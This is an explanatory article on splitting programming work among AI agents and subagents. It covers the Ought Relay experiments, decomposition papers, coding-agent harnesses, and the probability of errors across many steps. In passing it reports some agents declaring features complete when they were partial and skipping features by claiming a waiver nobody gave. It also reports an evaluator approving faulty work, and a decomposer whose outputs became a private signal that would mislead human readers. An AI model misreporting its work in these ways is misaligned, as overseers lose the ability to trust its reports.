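In a narrow sense, isolated workers can already do anything a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering prototype to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two small expressions, the software could reuse the recorded steps to evaluate every other one. So isolated workers can carry out a procedure that someone has already worked out, but it is much less clear that they can come up with one. A problem halfway through a maths textbook relies on concepts that the reader has built up over several chapters, and nobody can do that in 15 minutes. Work on a large, unfamiliar codebase seems similar.

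### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles and checks answers automatically. Most of the puzzles need a program to solve. One example is finding the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes on a problem, writing notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes. Players kept taking turns until someone computed the right answer or they stopped.

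The volunteers spent about 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The success rate was low, but the volunteers also did little work on each problem. They averaged about 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for a single person, and only 25 of the problems had at least five turns. One of the failures missed the right answer by 0.00000001.

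The failure of the longest chain is harder to excuse. Forty-one players, with up to 410 minutes between them, worked on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of the digits each number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand the puzzle and a long program written by strangers within ten minutes.

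One player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast primality test, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, the same player opened ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading. A primality test is easy to hand over because it means the same thing in every program. A bug may come from how several parts fit together, in which case no single part is the right one to hand over.

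Ought found three habits that seemed to help: simplifying the notes for the next player, writing tests for subproblems, and keeping a task list that marked good next steps. Such tests might have exposed the bug in the 41-player chain.

Ought treated Relay as exploratory and drew no firm conclusion about efficiency. The players had little experience of working this way and might have learned to split problems better with practice. Nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the problems under any arrangement, which makes it hard to attribute their failures to the splitting. Every player could also read the original problem, but the time limit kept them from understanding it. The experiment therefore tested frequent handovers more than strict factored cognition.

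Mosaic, a web application that Ought tested in the same period, came closer to the definition. Each participant saw a single question and could answer it or pass subquestions to other people, who saw only those subquestions. This produced a tree of questions, whereas Relay produced a chain. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people in each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds per workspace, the screen that held one question. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

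Some of that difficulty came from the experiment's design. Ought concluded that the time limits had made people frantic, and that limiting how much text could pass in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters, would be better. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. It judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But reading comprehension is very different from programming, and people who can practise together and agree on norms have an advantage over a model that starts each call with no memory of earlier ones.

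### Early tests on GPT-3

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tried the idea on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it and software could score the answers. In one experiment, the model simplified nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 one step at a time. The model wrote all the steps in one context, so it was using chain-of-thought, although EleutherAI presented the experiment as evidence for factored cognition.

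A second experiment did use separate calls. The task was to evaluate a function that relied on two values of another function, which might rely on two values of a third. One call listed the values it needed, further calls found them, and another call combined them. In the table, depth is the number of operations or functions nested inside each other.

| Depth | Expressions, step by step in one context | Expressions, direct answer | Functions, separate calls | Functions, direct answer |
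|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped a lot in relative terms. The gain on expressions didn't come merely from a longer output, because padding the direct prompt with spaces to the same length slightly lowered its score. But the scores fell quickly with depth, since the final answer depends on every step being right. The scores may also understate what separate calls could achieve, because the example prompts that EleutherAI published contain mistakes. One defines g(x) in terms of f(x + 1) and f(x − 3), but its worked example for g(5) uses f(3) and f(7) instead of f(6) and f(2).

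With worked steps in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 22.5% on MathQA, a set of maths word problems with five possible answers, where guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the hard part was getting from the words to the right calculation, which the worked steps didn't spell out. This fits the Relay results, where players could write a primality test quickly once someone had realised that they needed one.

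### Does a separate context beat a good prompt?

EleutherAI compared separate calls with direct answers, but never with step-by-step reasoning in one context on the same task. By 2023, sceptics were focusing on this comparison. They accepted that prompts could make a model think more productively, but doubted the benefit of starting a separate process to solve a subproblem and then passing the answer back up. They knew of no task where this beat good prompting, except contrived ones. Auto-GPT, a popular program that had a model set itself subtasks and work through them in a loop, didn't work well in practice, and code models seemed to produce whole solutions in one go. The sceptics expected developers to get further by training models on complete tasks than by designing ways to split them up.

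Another, more basic reason to think that isolation hurts is that nobody may know in advance whose knowledge will be relevant. In a meeting, someone may sit quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that they tried last week, and then explain why it failed. An isolated worker answers one question and leaves, so anything that nobody thinks to ask about goes unused. In the order tool, the call that read the owner's request has the information about refunds, but it is never shown the finished `check_order`, so it can't point out a problem with it.

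Supporters pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft through several prompted components and got worse when its developers removed some of them. Voyager shows that the software around a model can matter a lot, but not that the parts benefit from not seeing the whole. Supporters weren't sure of that benefit, and one estimate at the time gave a 50% chance that hiding context would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain-of-thought.

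Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. Their method has the same three stages as factored decomposition, but the model can keep splitting subproblems until it judges the parts simple enough to solve. They warn in the prompt that the "workers" will see neither the original problem nor the other subproblems.

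They used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 100 problems at each of six sizes. To make the comparison fair, they gave the single-context methods extra computation by sampling several solutions and having the model pick the most consistent answer. On short problems, splitting gave no advantage. It overtook the baseline at the following sizes:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Baseline, with several samples | Size at which splitting became better |
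|---|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word in a list | From the same task | Least-to-most | Between 20 and 50 words |
| Join one letter from each word in a list | From other tasks | Chain-of-thought | Between 10 and 20 words |
| Replace words with their lengths and reverse the list | From other tasks | Chain-of-thought | Between 5 and 7 words |

A simple formula accounts for the crossover. Let d be the probability that the model splits the problem correctly, m the probability that it merges the answers correctly, and s₁ to sₙ the probabilities that it solves each part. Then

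P(success with splitting) = d × m × s₁ × … × sₙ.

The success rate of splitting is a product of factors that are each at most 1. Splitting can therefore beat a direct attempt only if d × m, the chance that both the split and the merge work, exceeds the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Each part must also be easier than the whole. Suppose splitting and merging each work 95% of the time and each of four parts is solved 97% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.95² × 0.97⁴, or about 80%. This would be a large improvement for a model that solves the whole problem directly half the time, but no improvement for one that already solves it 80% of the time.

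The parts were not always as isolated as this suggests. The merging call received the problem it was merging for, and its prompt allowed it to correct mistakes. When a subproblem lost its data, and a worker received only "Reverse the following list:" without the list, the merging model would sometimes ignore the parts and solve the whole problem itself. This makes the system more reliable, but it means some of its successes came from a call that had the whole problem.

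Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that separate contexts beat a good prompt with similar computation, a result the sceptics hadn't seen. But they used the kind of contrived tasks that the sceptics had excluded. As in Khot and colleagues' letter-picking test, the parts barely depend on each other, and a coding agent would write one line of Python instead of splitting the list. The same reservation applies to a later result in which separate calls solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves.

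### A good split depends on the solver

In the experiments so far, whoever made the split had to guess what the next worker could manage. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make splits that suit a particular solver. In programming by example, a user gives inputs with the desired outputs, and software finds a program that turns one into the other. In one of their examples, the program turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them.

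One model, the decomposer, takes the inputs and the desired output and predicts what the next step should produce, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A second model, the synthesizer, receives the inputs and this intermediate list, but not the final output, and writes one operation meant to turn the inputs into that list. Software runs the operation, and the cycle repeats until the output is right or it reaches the step limit.

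The usual way to train the decomposer is to have it imitate the intermediate lists from a reference program. This can reward the wrong thing. The prediction [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] agrees with the correct list in three of five places, so it counts as a near miss. But no operation that treats each number alone can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers. Zenkner and colleagues therefore kept the imitation and added feedback from the synthesizer, whose weights they had frozen:

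1. The decomposer samples one intermediate list and also gives its top choice.
2. The synthesizer shows how probable it finds the reference operation when it receives each list.
3. If the sampled list makes the operation more probable than the top choice does, training makes the decomposer more likely to propose it. If it makes the operation less probable, training does the opposite.

The experiment used small models trained from scratch and averaged five runs of 1,000 tasks each. Deepcoder and Lambdabeam consist of list-processing tasks that can usually be split in several ways. The researchers predicted that feedback would make no difference on Robustfill, because it consists of text transformations whose steps must come in a fixed order.

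| Tasks | Imitation only | With feedback from the synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Deepcoder, longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Lambdabeam, longer programs than in training | 28.5% | 32.5% |
| Robustfill | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustfill, longer programs than in training | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The prediction about Robustfill was correct, which is good evidence that the gains elsewhere came from choosing better splits. More surprisingly, the better decomposer resembled the reference less. On Deepcoder, its intermediate list matched the reference in 31.7% of steps, compared with 79.2% for the decomposer trained by imitation alone. Yet the synthesizer wrote the reference operation 87.2% of the time with the better decomposer, up from 73.0% with the imitation-only one.

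In at least 55.5% of steps (87.2 minus 31.7), the synthesizer wrote the reference operation even though that operation does not produce the list it was given. The software never checks whether the two agree. The intermediate list seems to have become partly a private signal between the two models rather than a description of the subtask. The original factored cognition hypothesis called for subtasks that people can understand, but someone who read these lists to follow the program's progress would often be misled.

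The reference splits worked well. When Zenkner and colleagues gave the synthesizer the reference lists directly, it solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. With the trained decomposer, it still solved about 63 of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks and 110 of 2,000 Lambdabeam tasks on which the reference lists failed, almost always with a different program. A perfect copy of the reference would usually be best, but a decomposer that makes mistakes does better if the synthesizer can recover from them.

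There is less evidence for language models. Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 5 of 200 Deepcoder tasks directly and 15 when it predicted intermediate lists first. This favours splitting, but it is little evidence of what a good prompt could do for a strong model, since it comes from one small model that failed more than 90% of tasks either way. Fine-tuning brought the score to 56. From there, a further round of imitation raised it to 61 and training with feedback raised it to 69. The version trained with feedback solved 13 tasks that the imitation version missed and missed 5 that it solved, but this difference comes from a single training run and could easily be chance.

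Even the "longer" list programs had only five operations, and the user's examples specified the task completely, so there were no additional requirements, like the remark about refunds, to forget. Dependence on the solver may still matter for larger programs, because a plan or set of specifications that suits one model may not suit its successor. For example, Zenkner and colleagues' decomposer needs retraining whenever the synthesizer changes.

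## How do coding agents plan work and hand it out?

In an experiment on factored cognition, the researcher fixes what each worker may see. With a coding agent, what a subagent sees depends on the harness, on what the main agent writes when it delegates, and on which files the subagent opens. The details differ between products and change often. Those given here are for Claude Code as of November 2026 and Codex as of May 2026.

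### The loop and the plan

Anthropic divides Claude Code's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though the three blend in practice. For the order tool, the agent might open a sample order file, write `read_orders`, run it on the sample and read the error message. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another command, so the model judges whether the work is finished, and it is often wrong.

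Many agents also keep a written plan. Claude Code gives the model tools for creating and updating a task list, and Codex has a similar planning tool. The agent can write the whole plan first and then work through it, or it can revise the plan after each result. Suppose the plan for the order tool lists the four functions, and the sample file turns out to contain some dates written as 2026-03-02 and others as 02/03/2026. An agent that sticks to its plan may write a `check_order` that rejects half the orders, while one that replans can add a task to find out what the second format means. But a person can approve a fixed plan in advance and compare it with the finished program, and each revision risks dropping a requirement.

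In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write a full design for each of ten Linux programs before writing any code. The designs rarely needed major changes, but many ambiguities in the documentation became apparent only during coding, when features began to interact. Agents also failed to carry out parts of their designs. The design for `less`, a program for reading long files on screen, correctly included incremental scrolling, but the agents never built it, so the program accepted several options that had no effect.

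### What a subagent is told and what it returns

Anthropic documents what happens when Claude Code delegates a task:

1. The main agent writes a task message, for example "write `check_order`, which returns True if the date is real and the amount is a number".
2. The harness opens a fresh context with this message, a system prompt for that type of subagent, and usually the project's standing instructions from a file called `CLAUDE.md`. It also adds a short status report from git, the program that records and merges changes to the code. It leaves out the conversation with the user and the files that the main agent has read.
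3. The subagent runs its own loop, in which it can read files, edit them and run commands if its permissions allow.
4. The main agent receives the subagent's final report, but not the commands and output that led to it.

The owner's remark about refunds can therefore reach the subagent if the main agent repeats it, `CLAUDE.md` includes it, or the subagent finds it in another file. An ordinary subagent has no tool for asking the user questions. If it can't tell whether negative amounts are valid, it has to guess or raise the question with the main agent.

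Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. A fork's context would include the information about the refunds, so forking isn't factored cognition, even though the fork's later work stays in a separate context. A fork can also cost less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background, because the harness can reuse processing already done on the shared text.

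A subagent that returns only a report keeps the main agent's context short. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes two problems this avoids: useful information gets buried under noisy output, and performance declines as less relevant details fill the conversation. But the main agent then receives claims such as "all tests pass" without the evidence, unless it reruns the tests.

Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, while Claude Code can delegate without being asked. By default, Codex allows six open agent threads and one level of delegation. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. Claude Code's default limits are 20 subagents running at once and three levels below the main conversation.

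File edits are harder to combine than reports. A Claude Code subagent normally starts in the same folder as the main agent, so two subagents can edit the same file. To prevent this, the harness can give each one a worktree, a separate working copy of the project whose changes can be merged later. Claude Code's experimental agent teams let agents message each other but don't isolate them in worktrees, so Anthropic recommends giving each teammate different files to edit.

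Neither arrangement ensures that the parts fit together. One subagent might make `read_orders` return amounts as text while another writes `revenue_by_month` to add up numbers. If the functions are in different files, git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the program fails when it runs. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent shared state among the open problems for systems with several agents.

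### How work passes from one context to the next

A single agent has a similar problem when its conversation outgrows the context window. The harness can compact the conversation into a summary and let the same agent continue, or it can clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. He calls this "context anxiety". Starting a fresh agent solved the problem, but the handover then had to contain everything that agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, so Rajasekaran stopped clearing the context.

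Whether information survives compaction depends partly on where it came from. Claude Code reloads most of its startup material from disk afterward and, according to Anthropic, re-reads up to five files. Instructions that the user gave only in conversation survive only as far as the summary includes them. According to claudefa.st, a site about Claude Code, rules for particular file paths also drop out until the agent reads a matching file again. If the shop owner mentions refunds in the chat, the summary might keep only "validate the date and amount". The agent would then write `check_order` without knowing about the refunds, just as a badly briefed subagent would. If the remark is in the main `CLAUDE.md` instead, Claude Code reloads it in full.

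Agents on long tasks keep much of their state in files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini describes agents that began each session with an empty context. He told them to keep progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches. The finished code contains only what the agents kept, so without such a list a new agent might try the same failed fix again.

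Tests also preserve requirements from one context to the next. A test that includes a refund will fail whenever an agent breaks that rule, even if no agent remembers the owner's remark. Test output takes up context, so Carlini recommends printing only a few lines and saving the rest to a log file. Each error in the log should have the word ERROR and its cause on the same line, so an agent can find it with a simple search.

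Notes can also pass on mistakes, because an agent that reads that a feature is done may have little reason to check. Shafique and colleagues saw agents declare features complete when they had written only part of them. Other agents skipped features, claiming that someone had waived them, though the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had given none.

### Who decides where to split

A developer can set the main stages of the work before any agent starts. Shafique and colleagues used five stages, from reading the documentation to auditing security. Every program goes through the same stages, which makes the process predictable, but a small program goes through all five even if it doesn't need them.

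Alternatively, the model can decide how to divide the work as it runs. In an ordinary Claude Code session, the main agent decides when to start a subagent, writes its task, and decides what to do with its report. The main agent can change its plan if, for example, a sample file contains an unexpected date format. But it can also forget a task, delegate something that depends on the conversation, or stop too soon.

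Ordinary code can instead control the process and call the model only when a step needs judgment. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, describes one such system, i2code. A Python loop waits for the current automated build, checks for comments on the code, then takes the next task from a written plan, and repeats until no tasks remain. The code calls a coding agent to implement a task, repair a failed build, respond to comments or prepare a commit (a recorded set of changes). Richardson writes that giving the whole loop to an agent as one prompt was often unreliable because the agent would stop partway through. He bases this on his own experience and gives no measurements, but a Python loop that checks for remaining tasks does avoid that problem.

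In i2code, the code controls the order of the tasks more than how the work is split, because the tasks come from a plan that an earlier part of the system generated. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a JavaScript program that starts subagents and combines their results, and the harness runs it. According to Anthropic, intermediate results stay in the program's variables, so they don't fill the main agent's context. The model chooses the split once and the code then enforces it, but if the run fails partway through, finished work may have to be repeated.

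| System | Who chooses the parts | Who decides what runs next |
|---|---|---|
| Five-stage workflow | Developers choose the stages, and agents divide the work within them | The fixed sequence, with audits that can send work back |
| Ordinary Claude Code session | The main agent, during the work | The main agent, after each result |
| i2code | An earlier planning step | A Python loop |
| Dynamic workflow | The model, when it writes the script | The script |

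### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 harness assigns fixed roles to three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake could spread through everything built on it. The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator clicks through the running program as a person would, using a browser-control tool, and reports faults.

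Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. Detailed planning therefore happens just before the work. The evaluator then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the generator goes back to work.

Rajasekaran asked the harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program in which users could design and play simple 2D video games. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The planner had expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints, and the agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria.

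The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters that appeared on the screen didn't respond to the controls, because the connection between their definitions and the running game was broken. In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped a platform and then met a wall too high to jump. A coupling fault like the broken connection is easy to miss when looking at each editor separately, but an evaluator that plays the game has a good chance of finding it.

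This comparison is weak evidence for decomposition, though. It covers one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, and Rajasekaran doesn't report giving a single agent the same budget or telling it to play the game it had built. The gain could come from the planner's longer specification, the separate evaluator or the extra work.

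His later changes are more informative. With Opus 4.6 he removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. He kept the planner, because without it the generator built a less ambitious program. The evaluator now checked the work only after the generator had finished, but it still found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. The run shows that a stronger model could do without sprints on a large task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing them, because the model and the request had changed along with the harness.

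The evaluator's value also depended on the task. It still found faults in the hardest parts, but Rajasekaran considered it unnecessary overhead for work that the generator could already do reliably. It had needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions would find a real problem, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

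No main agent assigned the work. Each agent had its own container, an isolated environment with a copy of the code, and followed this cycle:

1. It chose a task and claimed it by adding a text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another.
2. It did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared project and removed its claim.
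3. The harness started a new session with an empty context.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The agents could not finish early because the harness restarted each one in an endless loop. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by killing every process of the type that ran it.

The arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

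Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to split the problem. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the failure. If it didn't, the program could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked separately, so the agents had to search for such pairs too.

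This solution required a correct compiler to compare against, and most new programs have no equivalent reference. The agents also didn't come up with the split themselves. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

Having many agents change one program caused other problems. The agents often wrote functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every change, which helped, but new features and fixes still frequently broke things. The agents also failed to make the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors small enough. It took up more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.

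Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang C compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Carlini had no single-agent run for comparison. The earlier Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real projects, so part of the improvement probably came from the newer model.

### Five stages and ten Linux programs

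Shafique and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten established Linux programs in C. The agents worked from the manuals and, where available, public tests. They couldn't run the original programs or read their code. A main agent ran each stage and divided its work among subagents:

1. An agent turns the manual into a checklist of features and writes tests for them.
2. An agent designs the program and writes an implementation plan. A separate critic reviews both, and a person decides what to do where the manual is unclear.
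3. Agents write the code one checklist item at a time, with fresh subagents working in parallel on items that don't depend on each other.
4. An agent with a clean context compares the program with the manual, and sends any faults back to the third stage.
5. Another fresh agent looks for security problems. After each repair, the program goes through the fourth stage again.

They divide the work partly because models do better on small, clearly specified problems. They cite Khot and colleagues for this, but the letter-picking tasks in that paper are much easier to separate than the features of a large program.

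The researchers compared the AI-written programs with the human-written originals using fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and looks for crashes and hangs. They found 5 distinct failures in the AI-written programs (2 crashes and 3 hangs) and 19 in the originals (15 crashes and 4 hangs). Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from existing libraries that the originals also used.

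This is a strong result for robustness, but fuzz testing doesn't check whether a program gives the right answer. Some of the new programs also avoided crashes by doing less. For example, the new version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided a crash because it never sets a locale, which tells a program what character encoding to use. It therefore silently discards any non-ASCII characters that a user types at its prompt.

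Getting the programs to do everything in the manual was harder. The new version of `make`, which builds software from its source files, passed every agent-written test and more than 20 rounds of fourth-stage audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered the missing features only when they used it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Fixing them took about another week. In `less`, eleven options still did nothing after four audits, even though 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests had checked only that the program accepted an option, not what the option did.

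Later audits caught some earlier mistakes. One auditor of `grep`, a text-search program, decided that a negative limit on the number of results should be an error, and an agent changed the program accordingly. The next auditor reread the manual, saw that a negative limit means no limit, and had the change reversed.

Shafique and colleagues compared the new programs only with human-written ones. They had no control in which a single Opus 4.8 agent wrote the same programs on a similar budget without dividing the work. A person also settled unclear points, sometimes by running the original program. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the model, the repeated testing, the human help and the division into stages on the robustness of the results.

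## When does splitting a task reduce errors, and when does it add them?

Neither Carlini's compiler nor the ten Linux programs had a comparison run in which the task was left whole. By simple probability, the result of such a comparison would depend on whether the added chances to catch mistakes at each split outweigh the added chances to make them.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, then

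P(all n steps are right) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Splitting the task improves these odds only if it makes the steps more reliable or their mistakes easier to catch.

Now add a checker that catches a share c of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. When it catches a mistake, the agent tries that step again, independently of the first attempt. Let P be the probability that the step finally accepted is right. Either the first attempt is right, with probability p, or it is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability (1 − p)c, and the agent is back where it started. So P = p + (1 − p)cP, which gives

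P = p / (1 − (1 − p)c).

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and all 100 succeed about 90% of the time. Majority voting needs no checker. If each step uses the majority answer from three independent attempts, that answer is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 99.97%, and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time.

The same formula works for an undivided task if the checker looks only at the finished result and the agent starts over each time the checker catches a failure. The table compares these arrangements. The last column does not include the work of checking.

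| Arrangement, for 100 steps at 99% | Chance of success | Work, compared with one plain run |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37% | 1 |
| Check the finished result, redo everything | 85% | 2.3 |
| Check each step, redo that step | 90% | 1.01 |
| Majority of three on each step | 97% | 3 |
| Check each step, with 20 faulty handoffs | 60% | 1.01 |
| Majority of three, with 20 faulty handoffs | 65% | 3 |

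Checking every step raises the success rate only from 85% to 90%, but it saves a lot of work because the agent repeats one step instead of a hundred. In the rows with handoffs, we assume that work passes between agents 20 times and that each handoff has a 2% chance of losing or garbling something without any later check detecting it. This alone multiplies the success rate by 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. Agents that check every step then succeed less often than a single agent that checks only at the end.

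Whether splitting a task reduces errors or adds them depends on c, which for code depends mostly on the quality of the tests. The value of c can be close to zero, as it was for the one-line bug that was still there after all 41 players in Ought's relay had taken their turns.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this arithmetic on an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

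Each call to the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, made one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. For every move, the software kept collecting answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If the right answer has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), so for s moves

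P(no mistakes) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the model achieved, taking a single answer per move would almost certainly produce a mistake somewhere. Requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need just a few more votes. If each call handled a longer run of moves, the computation needed would rise exponentially with the length of the run, because long sequences seldom come out exactly right and so few of them count as votes for the right answer.

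The errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

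In programming, this method seems best suited to repetitive work, such as making one well-understood change in thousands of files. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew the right split in advance, whereas finding the steps is a large part of most programming. They distinguish "execution", which they tested, from "insights", which they did not. Each move depended on a position that fits in a few lines, and it had exactly one right answer, so software could compare votes as text. Two correct versions of `revenue_by_month` might share hardly a line. Software could run both on the same inputs and compare the totals, but this could miss a bug in handling refunds unless someone thought to include a refund in the inputs.

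### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula pⁿ gives every step the same chance of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that real agents behave roughly this way. He used results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, on 170 tasks in software, security, reasoning and machine learning. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, then

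P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord thought this pattern would arise if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole.

The model also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts those tasks at a quarter to a sixth of the length. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate implies. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis had fitted a curve with one more parameter,

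P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the scale and k is now a shape, unrelated to the votes above. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

The curve can't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. If they did, that would be an argument against splitting, because every new subagent would start again in the early phase, when failure is most likely. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never fail, while the other half have a 50% chance of failing in every ten minutes. The agent succeeds on 75% of ten-minute tasks and 62.5% of twenty-minute tasks, whereas a constant failure rate across all tasks would give 56% for the longer ones. The overall failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each kind of task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards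 of AI agents* that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

In Zhao's experiments, two models were less likely to get the same steps right when those steps were part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, was given chains of calculations in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. The 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when it had to do 96. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens.

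Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, and its error rate went back to about that of a short task. This is some of the better evidence for splitting, because the steps were identical. However, in a real project the correct starting value would have to come from a reliable check. The tasks were also pure calculation, with no files to read or commands to run.

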